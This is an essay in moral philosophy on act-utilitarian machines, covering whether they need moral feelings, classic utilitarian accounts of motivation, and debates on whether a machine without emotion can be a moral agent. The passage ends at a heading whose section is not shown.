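# The role of moral feelings in building act-utilitarian machines

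## What an act-utilitarian machine is and where feeling could enter

Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the available one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the view its classic form. An act-utilitarian machine is a program or robot that applies this standard to each choice it makes. It estimates how each available act would affect everyone's welfare, adds up the effects and chooses the act with the best total. Researchers have built a few such machines since the early 2000s, most of them prototypes. They are a type of artificial moral agent, a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do.

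Moral feelings are emotions with a moral object, such as sympathy, guilt, remorse, shame or indignation. People who try to do the most good have these feelings and rely on them, but a machine may have none. Whether that is a disadvantage depends on what the feelings do for people.

The definition above leaves open what makes a consequence good. Utilitarians agree that it is well-being, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that they disagree about what well-being is. Preference theorists identify it with people getting what they want, and objective-list theorists with a set of goods that are worth having in themselves. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so under hedonistic act utilitarianism the right act produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Pleasure can be a bodily sensation, but a mother can also be pleased that her daughter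 gets good grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes hedonists who value both kinds of pleasure and others who value only the second.

### The choice rule

Nobody knows in advance everything that an act will bring about. The classic utilitarians made rightness depend on actual consequences, foreseen or not. A machine that has to choose now can only work with probabilities, so its rule uses expected consequences. Write *a* for an act, *o* for a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) for the probability of that outcome if the machine does *a*, and W(*o*) for the total welfare of everyone affected. The expected welfare of the act is then

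EW(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × W(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*.

The total W(*o*) is itself a sum,

W(*o*) = w₁(*o*) + w₂(*o*) + … + wₙ(*o*),

with one term for each moral patient, that is, each being whose welfare counts for its own sake. In the hedonistic version each w is that being's pleasure minus its pain. The machine works out EW for every act open to it and takes the act with the highest value. If two acts tie for first place, both are right.

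In this example, a home-care robot must decide at eleven at night whether to wake an old man who has fallen asleep without taking his painkiller. His daughter, who has work in the morning, is asleep in the next room. The numbers are invented, with 0 standing for an undisturbed night.

| Act | What happens | Probability | Father | Daughter | Total | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
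| Wake him | He takes the tablet and dozes off again | 0.8 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Wake him | He takes the tablet and lies awake | 0.2 | −5 | −1 | −6 | −1.2 |
| Let him sleep | He sleeps through | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let him sleep | He wakes in pain and she sits up with him | 0.2 | −10 | −8 | −18 | −3.6 |

Waking him comes to −2.8 and letting him sleep to −3.6, so the robot should wake him, even though four times out of five the night would have gone well without the tablet. If the calculation leaves out the daughter, waking him comes to −2.6 and letting him sleep to −2.0, so the robot should let him sleep.

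Comparing the daughter's −8 with her father's −10 assumes that someone has already put both people's feelings on one scale. A person's choices show which of two things they prefer, but not whether that preference is stronger than someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many proposed solutions, all of which have been criticized. Builders must adopt one of them, knowingly or not, before their machine can run the formula.

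### What makes an act right, and how to decide

The formula can serve as a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, and as a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. Someone can accept it as the criterion but reject it as the procedure because they think people would do less good by stopping to sum probabilities before every act than by relying on sound habits. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls this position indirect utilitarianism and associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. In Hare's version, two-level utilitarianism, people follow trained rules and feelings in daily life and calculate welfare only when conditions allow.

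Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. He adds that this can be problematic for those who, like act utilitarians, deny that rules play any part in making an act right.

The distinction between the utilitarian criterion and the procedure for making decisions still applies to a machine, even though machines do arithmetic easily. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the amount of computation required among the practical obstacles. Computing utility in time may take heuristics or approximations, and someone must then verify that the approximate answer is still correct. The survey also notes that consequences are hard to identify beforehand and that a designer must decide how far ahead, and in how much detail, to follow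 them. A working machine will therefore use a procedure that falls short of the full utility calculation, and people can ask how closely its results match the criterion.

All this bears directly on feeling, because the criterion contains no mention of what the agent felt. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the case of John, who means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed himself, tells her the truth. A Kantian, who judges an act partly by the intention behind it, will condemn what John did. An act utilitarian looks at Sally's journey and finds nothing wrong with the act, whatever he may think of John. By the same reasoning a robot that wakes the old man without a flicker of concern does just as right an act as a tender-hearted nurse would, provided the effects are the same. (They may not be. He might find the nurse's kindness a comfort, and that comfort would go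 into the sum.)

A feeling could still have a place in the decision procedure if it helped the agent pick the best act more often or more quickly.

### Why builders took the theory up

Most moral theories are hard to program, but act utilitarianism already includes an algorithm, which Bentham called "moral arithmetic". Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the problems with its main rivals: rules conflict or need many exceptions, and virtues are character traits, which a machine may not have. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described the hedonistic form of act utilitarianism as "the one theory that clearly attempts to make ethics computable", and they began their research by programming it in a system named Jeremy. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise says the main link between consequentialism and artificial moral agents is the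 theory's "inherently algorithmic nature".

Anderson and colleagues went further and suggested that an ideal machine might follow the theory better than people do. Its programmers could make it calculate strictly where a person would estimate, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible act. People favour themselves and those they love largely because of what they feel. On this argument the machine's lack of feeling is an advantage, though it may also leave the machine without something it needs.

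Tolmeijer and colleagues sorted 49 papers, describing 48 ethical machines, by moral theory. Nearly all the consequentialist machines used act utilitarianism. The main alternative, rule utilitarianism, judges an act by whether it fits the rules that would do the most good. So few machines used it that the reviewers dropped the distinction from their classification. The consequentialist class was small, with nine papers against fifteen for machines built on duties and rules. Designs that combined the two approaches in a fixed order usually put duties first. The newest systems in the classification date from 2018, so the result describes hand-built prototypes, not the language models that came later.

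Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, repeat the finding about act utilitarianism without retesting it. Their own literature review found far more discussion of utilitarianism than of, for example, a principle of doing no harm, and they suggest that researchers use utilitarianism because it is well known.

Adding up utility is easier than measuring it. In trolley problems, a programmer can set utility equal to the number of survivors, but Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that outside such problems people care about happiness and well-being. There are ways to measure these, and different measures can give different answers. Health economists, for example, use the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by how healthy it is. A hedonistic machine must estimate how much pleasure or pain each act will cause each person. People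 get much of this information through their own feelings.

### Four jobs a feeling can do

A feeling can be evidence of other people's welfare. A nurse changing a dressing sees her patient's jaw tighten, and she winces. She infers from her wince that the patient is in pain, and roughly how much. Her sympathy gives her an estimate of one of the w's in the formula.

A moral feeling can also count as welfare. A surgeon who loses a patient may feel guilty for months. The guilt is painful whether or not he deserves it and whether or not it makes him a better surgeon, and on the hedonistic theory that pain goes into W along with everybody else's.

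When there is no time to calculate, a feeling can guide judgement. A driver sees a ball roll out between two parked cars and brakes in fright, before she has even thought of a child. Her fear leads her to do what she would have chosen if she had had time to calculate.

A feeling can also move the agent to act. Suppose a man works out that he would do more good on Saturday by helping his neighbour move house than by watching football, but he stays on the sofa. A more accurate estimate would not help him, since he already knows which would do more good. Then he pictures her carrying the boxes down alone, and shame gets him up. Philosophers call whatever moves an agent to do what it judges right its moral motivation, and Mill, for example, gave conscience this role. The formula does not include motivation, which comes in after the agent has compared its options and before it acts.

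In people, a single emotion often does all of this at once. Someone who feels remorse after snapping at a friend learns from the feeling that the friend is hurt, suffers a little herself, holds back the next time and goes to apologise. But an engineer can try to build one of these effects into a machine without the others.

### The machine's own states

An act-utilitarian machine already includes other people's feelings in its calculation. In the table, the old man's pain is the −10 and his daughter's exhaustion is the −8. A hedonistic machine would count only feelings, even if it felt nothing itself. The dispute is over whether the machine can also include its own states.

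"Feeling" here means either functional or felt affect, where affect is the general term for emotions, moods, and pleasant or unpleasant states. Functional affect is an internal state that plays the role of an emotion by evaluating, directing attention, and changing behaviour, whether or not anything is felt. Felt affect is an emotion that its bearer consciously experiences. Suppose the care robot has a variable that rises when someone nearby shows distress. As it rises, the robot drops its other tasks, attends to that person, and becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did just before. The variable is functional affect because it plays the role of concern. Engineers can establish this by reading the program and watching the robot, but there is no agreed test for whether the robot also experiences anything.

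Functional affect is enough for reporting, and the machine may not need even that. The robot needs a good estimate of the father's pain, and if a camera and a trained classifier provide one, sympathy adds nothing. A common objection is that only a being with feelings can appreciate what others feel. Insofar as this is a claim about accuracy, researchers can test it by comparing the machine's estimates with people's own reports of what they feel.

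Much the same is true of guidance. The driver's fear was useful because it was fast and usually right, and a signal inside a machine can be both without being felt. It is still unclear whether an emotion-like signal works better than an ordinary rule of thumb.

The position is reversed when the question is whether affect counts as welfare. On the hedonistic theory, functional affect adds nothing to the total, because a variable that nobody feels is not a pain, whereas felt affect would count in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classic utilitarianism includes the claims that consequences for all sentient beings matter, that like benefits to different beings weigh the same, and that it makes no difference whether one judges the outcome from the agent's position or an observer's. A robot that could suffer would therefore be a moral patient, and its suffering would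 weigh as much as the same suffering in anyone else.

That can change what the robot ought to do. Let waking people distress it, at a certain cost of −1. Waking the old man now comes to −3.8 against −3.6 for letting him sleep, and the robot should leave him alone. If the distress is merely functional, the extra term is zero and he gets his tablet. (A preference theorist might draw the line elsewhere, since a machine could perhaps want things without feeling anything.)

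Motivation is the hardest of the four to place. When the robot finishes comparing acts, its program carries out the winning one, with no temptation to do something easier. If moral motivation is whatever moves an agent to do what it judges right, that last step of the program may qualify, without any felt or functional affect. Someone who thinks moral action involves caring will reply that the old man's pain isn't what moves the robot to go to his bedside. On that view, the robot would need felt concern, or at least a functional state that responds to his pain as such. Measuring the robot's accuracy can't settle the disagreement, because people on both sides may agree about every act it performs.

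## Arguments about motive: what moves a utilitarian to act

Utilitarians have to explain both why the act with the best total is the right one and why anyone would do it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham used pain and pleasure to explain both. He argued that a legislator's only goal should be the happiness of the community, which consists of pleasure and freedom from pain. But because only pain or pleasure can ultimately get a person to act, the legislator also has to use them as tools.

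### Bentham on sanctions and feelings

Bentham called a source of pain or pleasure a sanction when it gives force to a rule of conduct. He counted four sanctions, which did not include a person's own conscience. He illustrated them with a fire that destroys a man's goods, where the loss is the same in each case and only its source differs. If the man forgot to put out his candle, the loss is a punishment of the physical sanction, which works through the ordinary course of nature. If a magistrate sentenced him to it, it belongs to the political sanction. If his neighbours withheld help because they disliked his character, it belongs to the moral or popular sanction. If God sent the fire because of the man's sins, it belongs to the religious sanction.

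Bentham relied on people's feelings to make them behave, but he would not let feelings decide what is right. He attacked the principle of sympathy and antipathy, by which a person approves or condemns an act merely because he feels disposed to. ("Sympathy" here means approval, not compassion.) Bentham mocked it as a guide to sentencing: "if you hate much, punish much". He thought a principle should give people something outside their feelings to check them against, whereas this one treats the feeling as its own justification.

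He granted that antipathy probably agrees with utility more often than not, since people tend to hate what hurts them. But they don't always know what hurts them, and a man who suffers under a new tax may never trace it to the neighbour who dodged the old one. Antipathy also tends to be too severe, because any difference of taste or opinion can provoke it, though it is sometimes too lenient towards distant harms that nobody can see.

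Bentham separated the motive of an act, which causes a person to do it, from the ground, which justifies it. Suppose a woman reports a thief out of resentment, and the report does good. Her resentment explains the report, but only its good effects justify it. If she always acted on her resentment, she would often do harm.

Bentham ranked motives by how reliably they lead to good acts. He put good-will first, because the acts that utility requires are the ones that the widest and best-informed benevolence would favour. Love of reputation came next. It works only so far as other people are likely to find out, whereas good-will works as strongly in secret. Good-will can still lead to bad acts if it is narrow. A father may wrong a crowd of strangers for his son's sake because he never thinks of their interests.

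### Mill on conscience

John Stuart Mill complained in *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833) that Bentham's list of motives included sympathy but left out conscience, so that nobody would guess from it that a human being had ever done something merely because it was right. Mill thought a person could have one without much of the other: some people with weak sympathies have a strong feeling of justice, and some kind people have hardly any sense of obligation. He also thought Bentham had missed how conscience usually works. A man may refrain from a crime because he foresees punishment or remorse, but he may just as easily find the very thought of it too painful to dwell on, so the pain that stops him comes before the act. Mill considered only a man deterred in this second way really virtuous.

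Nearly thirty years later, Mill asked in *Utilitarianism* what could make the utilitarian standard binding. The external sanctions he identified are chiefly the hope of favour and fear of displeasure from other people or from God, though he also included sympathy and affection for other people, which are feelings too. The internal sanction, which is the same whatever moral standard a person holds, is "a pain, more or less intense, attendant on violation of duty". Anyone who wants to do wrong must first break through this mass of feeling, and will probably feel it again afterwards as remorse. In practice conscience also draws on love, fear, religious feeling, childhood memories and the wish for other people's esteem, and Mill thought this mixture explained why obligation seems mysterious.

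If conscience is only a feeling, a person might ignore it or get rid of it when it becomes inconvenient. Mill replied that people who believe duty is an objective fact silence their consciences too. Whatever they believe about the origin of duty, their own feeling moves them, in proportion to its strength. He conceded that the internal sanction has no hold on someone who lacks the feeling, but added that no other morality would have a hold on that person either, and that only external sanctions could keep them in line. This defends utilitarianism against the charge that it is worse off than its rivals, but it gives someone without a conscience no new reason to act well.

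Mill believed that people acquire moral feelings, and that education can attach them to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. A strong conscience is therefore no evidence that the person who has it is right. This view also raises a difficulty for Mill, because if teachers had attached the feeling of duty to the general happiness arbitrarily, educated people might realise this and stop feeling it. Mill answered that the connection has a natural basis in the social feelings, above all the desire to be in unity with other people. People who live among equals have to consider one another's interests, and when they cooperate, they come to treat a shared interest as their own, at least for a time. As society becomes more equal, people grow up unable to imagine disregarding others altogether. Mill thought that if schools and institutions taught this feeling as they had once taught religion,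 the danger would be that it became too strong and interfered with people's freedom.

This is a psychological prediction, which Mill supported with observation and hope more than evidence. He admitted that in most people the social feeling is much weaker than their selfish feelings, and that many don't have it at all. The mechanism also depends on living with equals, and Mill made an exception for masters and slaves. It is less clear how the mechanism would make anyone care about animals or people not yet born, whose welfare counts in the utilitarian total but who can't insist on fair terms.

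### Smart's generalized benevolence

Mill used feeling to get people to follow the utilitarian standard, and J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian writing a century later, also used it to get them to accept that standard. In *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*, Smart (1961) adopted non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts. On this view, people's ultimate moral principles depend on their ultimate attitudes and preferences, so a utilitarian can't prove his principle to someone who doesn't share the attitude behind it and can only appeal to attitudes his listeners already have.

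Smart appealed to generalized benevolence, a disposition to seek happiness, or good consequences of some kind, for all mankind or perhaps all sentient beings. He expected to find this sentiment in any group worth discussing ethics with. Some of his listeners might also feel bound by traditional rules they learned as children. He hoped to win them over by clearing up confusions and showing cases where keeping a rule would cause misery that breaking it would prevent.

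A person who is utilitarian out of benevolence still uses the external check that Bentham wanted. She decides which act is right by looking at what each act would do to people's welfare, rather than by examining her own benevolence, which explains only why she accepts that check. Her view can look like the principle that Bentham mocked because it rests morality on a sentiment.

If a man has no benevolence at all, Smart can still correct his factual errors and point out his inconsistencies. But if none remain, the man makes no mistake in rejecting utilitarianism, though other people can still condemn and restrain him. Mill was in a stronger position, at least in theory, because he thought he could offer a kind of proof of the principle of utility, which would apply to a heartless man whether or not it moved him.

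Smart also needs benevolence to override people's other concerns. Most people who wish everyone well also care about keeping promises or giving people what they deserve. Someone may be very benevolent and still refuse to punish an innocent man, even though she sees that punishing him would do more good, because she doesn't let benevolence override everything else.

### Hume and the need for a desire

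Mill and Smart both assumed that knowing which act would do the most good is not enough to make anyone do it. David Hume gave the classic argument for this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that reason can compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover facts, especially about causes and effects. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes. If he did not care about paying, the total would not move him to act. Reason can show people how to get what they want or avoid what they dislike, but it cannot make them want or dislike anything to begin with. Hume concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions".

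Hume then argued that moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone, because moral convictions influence what people do and reason alone never does. He traced these distinctions to sentiment. *Utilitarianism and Phenomenology* explains that he still thought the difference between virtues and other qualities was the same for all well-informed and thoughtful people, so it was not a matter of private taste.

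Hume used "passion" for calm feelings as well as strong emotions. He thought that some passions, such as kindness to children, are often so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel, and mistake them for reason. A woman who sends money to a famine appeal every January without feeling any strong emotion may still be acting on a passion in his sense. However, Hume was less hopeful than Smart about benevolence towards everyone. In the *Treatise* he denied that people love mankind merely as such, apart from personal qualities, services or some relation to themselves. In his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he accepted that people have a general sentiment of humanity, which might be too weak to make them act but would still lead them to prefer what helps mankind to what harms it, other things being equal.

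The modern Humean theory of motivation drops most of Hume's psychology and keeps the claim that an action needs both a belief and a desire. Suppose Ruth believes that driving her neighbour to hospital would do more good than anything else she could do this morning. She'll go if she also wants to help him, or wants to do whatever is best, or wants the street to think well of her. If she has no such desire, she'll stay in. Bentham held a similar view about belief. According to Steven Sverdlik's historical survey in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* (2016), Bentham saw that a motive leads to different acts depending on what the agent believes. For example, a man who wants to do God's will acts on whatever he takes God's will to be.

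Michael Smith defended the Humean theory in 1987 with an argument about goals. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. A belief should fit the world, so if Ruth believes the tank is full and the gauge reads empty, she should change her mind. But if her goal is a full tank and the gauge reads empty, she should change the world to fit her goal, by buying petrol. States that the world should be changed to fit are desires, so anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

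Thomas Nagel had already questioned how much such an argument could prove. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) he agreed that a desire is present whenever someone acts intentionally, but argued that a belief can sometimes produce the desire. Ruth may want to drive her neighbour simply because she has recognised that he needs to get there. If Nagel is right, the Humean is correct that desire accompanies action but wrong that reason depends on an earlier desire. Neither side needs to suppose that Ruth feels any particular emotion when she acts, since even the Humean theory requires only a desire, which need not be an emotion.

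### Knowing the best act and not caring

Suppose Carl knows that giving away his second car would do more good than keeping it, and he says that giving it away is the right thing to do. He never drives the car and isn't tempted to keep it, but he feels no inclination to do what he says is right.

Internalists about moral judgement hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, though the motivation may be weak and other desires may outweigh it. So an internalist will deny that Carl has sincerely judged that he ought to give the car away. He may be using "right" to report what other people call right, as R. M. Hare suggested of such speakers. Smith defended a weaker version in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which says that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This version allows that a woman who volunteered for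 years and then fell into a depression can still believe that she should help but feel no motivation to do so, because her depression prevents the judgement from motivating her as it would if she were well.

Externalists think the motivation comes from something besides the judgement, usually a desire to do what is right or a concern for other people. They can take Carl at his word. He understands morality, he has reached the correct conclusion and he doesn't care. David Brink, who defended both externalism and a form of utilitarianism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), argued that such a person, an amoralist, is perfectly conceivable. Smith answered that the example assumes what it should prove. Imagine a woman blind from birth who uses an instrument to apply colour words correctly. People disagree about whether she fully understands the word "red", and her correct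 answers don't settle it. In the same way Carl's correct answers don't settle whether he is making moral judgements. (Philosophers have also brought patients with impaired emotion into this argument.)

Carl also believes that giving the car away has the best total consequences. Internalists claim only that the further judgement that he ought to give it away must move him, not that this belief about welfare must. A utilitarian who thinks that "right" simply means "having the best total consequences" will see no difference between the two, and will have a hard time being an internalist. For a non-cognitivist such as Smart they are very different, because Carl can be correct about the consequences without having the attitude that a moral judgement expresses.

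Smith's main argument against externalism starts from changes of mind. If someone persuades a good person that she has been wrong about which party to vote for, her motivation normally changes along with her judgement. Externalists can explain this by saying that she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends, fairness and other people's welfare, rather than about rightness as such, and that caring only about "doing what is right" would make a fetish of morality. Externalists reply that a person can have both kinds of concern, and that the general one is useful when she has to find out what is right.

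Neither side has won this dispute, but for practical purposes both agree that Carl won't give the car away until something in him changes other than his estimate of the consequences.

### Sympathy or the sense of duty

Concern for people corresponds roughly to sympathy, and concern to do what is right corresponds roughly to the sense of duty. In *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, Sverdlik (1999) asked whether either is the better motive. He described sympathy as believing that someone is badly off, wanting to help them for their own sake and usually feeling some unease. People act from the sense of duty when they do something because they are convinced it is right. Immanuel Kant thought that in such cases reason moves people without any desire, and that only this motive gives an act moral worth. Mill would instead trace the sense of duty to the feeling of conscience.

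Kant imagined a kindly man who loses his sympathy for others because of his own sorrows but still helps them out of duty. Sverdlik replied that the sense of duty can probably fail too, and that sympathy may be valuable when people feel it, even if they sometimes don't. Kantians also point out that sympathy can lead people to act wrongly, as when a juror votes for the plaintiff she pities despite the evidence. But people have also committed atrocities while believing that they were doing their duty.

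Barbara Herman, a contemporary Kantian, argued that when sympathy leads to the right act, it does so by luck, because the sympathetic person wasn't trying to do what was right. Sverdlik compared two gifts of $100. In the first, he consults a horoscope and gives the money to the fourth person who walks into the room, who happens to need it for medical care. In the second, he knows about the medical need and gives out of compassion. He argued that only the first gift is right by luck, since in the second he is responding to the need that makes helping right.

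The reply is weaker if act utilitarianism is true. The second gift is then right only if no other use of the $100 would do more good, and compassion for the person in the room doesn't prompt anyone to check. Bentham noticed the same problem with the father who never thinks of the strangers.

Other philosophers have argued that sympathy is the better motive. Henry Sidgwick thought that people find benefits more acceptable when the giver acts with affection, and that there is "something harsh and dry" about benefits given without it. Bernard Williams, too, thought that people sometimes need a human gesture. Sverdlik answered that a fair comparison must hold everything else constant, including friendship and the help itself. He imagined collapsing in a strange city and waking to find two people looking after him equally well, one out of compassion and the other out of duty. He didn't think he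 would be more grateful to either of them.

Sverdlik found it harder to decide about cases in which the gesture itself is what helps. In Jackie Robinson's first season in major league baseball, when crowds were abusing him for being black, his teammate Pee Wee Reese walked over and put a hand on his shoulder. Sverdlik imagined a similar gesture in an office, from a colleague too depressed to feel compassion but determined to stand by a man others are taunting. He doubted that the man would value this gesture less than a compassionate one, and tentatively concluded that neither motive is better. His evidence is his own reactions to imagined cases, and other people may react differently.

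Holding everything else constant also removes some differences that matter to a utilitarian. Lawrence Blum had claimed that a sympathetic subway passenger is more likely to notice that someone is tired and needs a seat. Sverdlik set this aside because he wanted to compare the motives of people who already know about the need. But if Blum is right, sympathetic people will relieve more suffering because they notice more of it, and that would be a good utilitarian reason to encourage sympathy.

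Most classic utilitarians held that the motive does not affect whether an act is right, but in his 2016 essay Sverdlik argued for rare exceptions. In his example, one grandchild visits her grandmother because she enjoys playing cards with her. Another finds the visits disagreeable and goes only out of duty, and her grandmother can tell. He gave the resulting happiness as follows:

| Act | Grandchild | Grandmother | Total |
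|---|---|---|---|
| Grandchild who enjoys cards visits | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grandchild who enjoys cards stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Dutiful grandchild visits | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Dutiful grandchild stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The first grandchild ought to visit and the second ought not to, and Sverdlik attributed the difference to their motives. The example shows that a motive can alter an act's effects. It does not show that the sense of duty spoils a visit, because the second grandchild also dislikes cards, and that dislike would account for the bad afternoon. The grandmother is no worse off when this grandchild visits than when she stays away, so the verdict against visiting depends entirely on the grandchild's own loss.

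Act utilitarianism doesn't imply that the best motive is always a desire to maximise utility. John Austin, a follower of Bentham, remarked in 1832 that no sound utilitarian had ever wanted a lover to kiss his mistress for the sake of the common good. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, developed the point with the example of an art lover who stays too long at the cathedral at Chartres, misses his dinner and has to drive at night, which he hates. He would have done slightly more good by leaving earlier. But to leave at the best moment, he would have had to care more about utility than about the cathedral, and then he would have enjoyed it much less. The motive that does the most good overall can therefore lead to acts that are wrong by the act-utilitarian standard.

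The utilitarian standard does not mention the agent's feelings, but its main defenders relied on feeling to get people to follow it. Bentham relied on the fear of pain and on good-will, Mill on conscience and the social feelings, and Smart on benevolence.

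## Arguments about machines: whether one that feels nothing can have a moral motive

A care robot that feels nothing can still bring an old man his medicine, though it doesn't fear punishment and the thought of neglecting him causes it no pain. Some philosophers say that such a machine has no moral motivation, so nothing it does is moral action. Others say that its objective, the quantity its program maximises, plays the role that a desire plays in a person. One could also hold that a machine needs no motive as long as it does the right thing.

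### Véliz on moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends the view that moral motivation disappears without feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being identical to a person in body and behavior but without experiences. Véliz's zombies give to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult and betray just as people do, but they never feel empathy, guilt or shame. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, because algorithms help decide whom to hire and whom to jail, and there is little evidence that they feel anything.

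Zombies could clearly do good and harm, but so can the weather. Véliz asks whether they could be moral agents, beings that act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. Her argument that algorithms cannot be moral agents runs as follows:

1. An algorithm feels nothing.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
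5. So an algorithm is not a moral agent.

Véliz uses "feeling" to mean at least the capacity for pleasure and pain. She admits that she can't prove algorithms lack this capacity, but she can't prove that rocks lack it either. She suspects that feeling requires a living body.

She supports the second premise partly with Hume's theory of motivation. She also argues that valuing requires understanding, and that understanding harm requires experience. A person considering an act imagines the pain it might cause, remembers what pain is like and flinches. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour because they have felt other pains. A being that has never felt any pain has no such memory to use, and its "values" would just be items on a list, each with a numerical weight.

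In support of the third premise, Véliz says that a reason is something that matters to the agent. If a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it, Véliz says that the robot is following an instruction, with no desire to relieve her arms and no idea how aching arms feel. If a zombie steps off someone's foot when she says it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason.

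The Humean theory doesn't fully support the second premise, because it requires only a desire for a motive, and a desire need not be an emotion. To conclude that a machine without feelings has no desires, Véliz must also assume that only beings capable of feeling can have desires, which her opponents deny.

Véliz's shopping example also fits an act-utilitarian robot less well, because it describes a robot with a rule about people carrying heavy things. An act-utilitarian robot has no such rule. It estimates that the woman's arms ache, includes the ache in its total, and offers to help because helping gives the best total. If she were enjoying the exercise, it would leave her alone. Her discomfort explains what the robot does, much as it would explain what a kind neighbour does. Véliz can reply that the discomfort still doesn't matter to the robot. But the robot and the neighbour respond to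 the same facts, so Véliz and her opponents would then be disagreeing about what it means for something to matter.

Véliz also argues that machines without feeling will behave worse. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering has to give it something it can detect, such as frowns or tears. But a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even if the child cries. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but there will always be cases nobody foresaw. A welfare maximiser can handle the vaccination case because it weighs a minute of crying against the risk of measles. But it must still estimate everyone's welfare from faces, words and choices, which can mislead it just as they can mislead people.

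### Sparrow on whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases his argument on the work of Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He follows the advice and sleeps soundly. Sparrow hopes most readers will agree that this is a caricature of moral reasoning. But nobody would object if a man called Brian used an app to calculate the cost of his mortgage and acted on the answer.

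Sparrow explains the difference by saying that moral decisions are personal. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can make Adam's decision for him. If Adam comes to think he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, however good the advice was. Sparrow can't imagine a machine in this position, because guilt could not blight its life, nor forgiveness transform it. He concludes that a machine's decisions are never really decisions *for* the machine. He also thinks that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person who gives it, so words that are banal on a tea towel can be profound when they come from someone who has lived by them.

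Sparrow accepts that engineers can build machines whose choices have better or worse consequences, but he denies that producing good consequences makes a machine ethical. An act utilitarian will have trouble seeing what such a machine lacks, because she thinks the right choice depends on the expected welfare of the father, Adam, the three patients and anyone else affected, and that everyone with the same facts should reach the same answer. Adam's grief goes into the total like anyone else's. His problem is harder than Brian's, but of the same kind. So Sparrow's argument counts against act utilitarianism as much as against moral machines, and a committed act utilitarian already rejects its main premise.

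She might still agree that remorse is useful, because a person who expects to regret a careless decision may check the facts more thoroughly than Adam did. But this is a claim about the effects of remorse, which another mechanism might also produce.

### The comparison with psychopaths

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) asked whether artificial agents are really agents and considered the moral significance of how they appear to people. He later compared moral robots without emotions with psychopaths, arguing that if morality depends on emotion, such robots can at most follow rules. He thought they would be dangerous and would not want one even as a soldier, because emotions help people recognize what matters morally in a situation.

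Newspapers now often compare AI to psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines the comparison and includes a lack of moral emotions among the traits that AI agents and psychopaths share. But psychopaths also have selfish desires, which an act-utilitarian robot lacks, and this affects how dangerous each is. A psychopath who cheats a widow usually wants her money for himself, whereas the robot has no use for it unless spending it elsewhere would do more good. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, also cites research showing that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves. A machine without emotions need not have any of these deficits.

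Véliz uses psychopaths to answer people who think that machines will become moral agents once they are intelligent enough. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. They do feel pleasure and pain, so she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency and that moral emotions may be necessary too. She also mentions that psychopaths' tolerance of pain correlates with their callousness, which may mean that people who feel less pain respond less to the pain of others.

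Coeckelbergh suggested building robots that learn to appear to have emotions, and so to appear fully moral, rather than giving up on moral robots. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because people also rely on appearances with one another. For example, a patient who believes that her nurse is sorry for her is going by the nurse's face and voice.

Following Wittgenstein, Sparrow says that people usually see sorrow in another person's face without inferring it from evidence. With a machine, though, they can always doubt that its output matches anything inside it, however much output it produces. To attribute remorse to a machine, they would need to be able to tell real remorse from pretence, and he thinks they could do that only if the machine had an expressive face and body and shared a life with people.

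An act utilitarian has a reason to like Coeckelbergh's proposal, because a robot that appears concerned may comfort the old man. But the appearance of concern doesn't cause the robot to go to his bedside, so the proposal changes how people respond to the robot without giving it a motive.

### An objective that does the work of a desire

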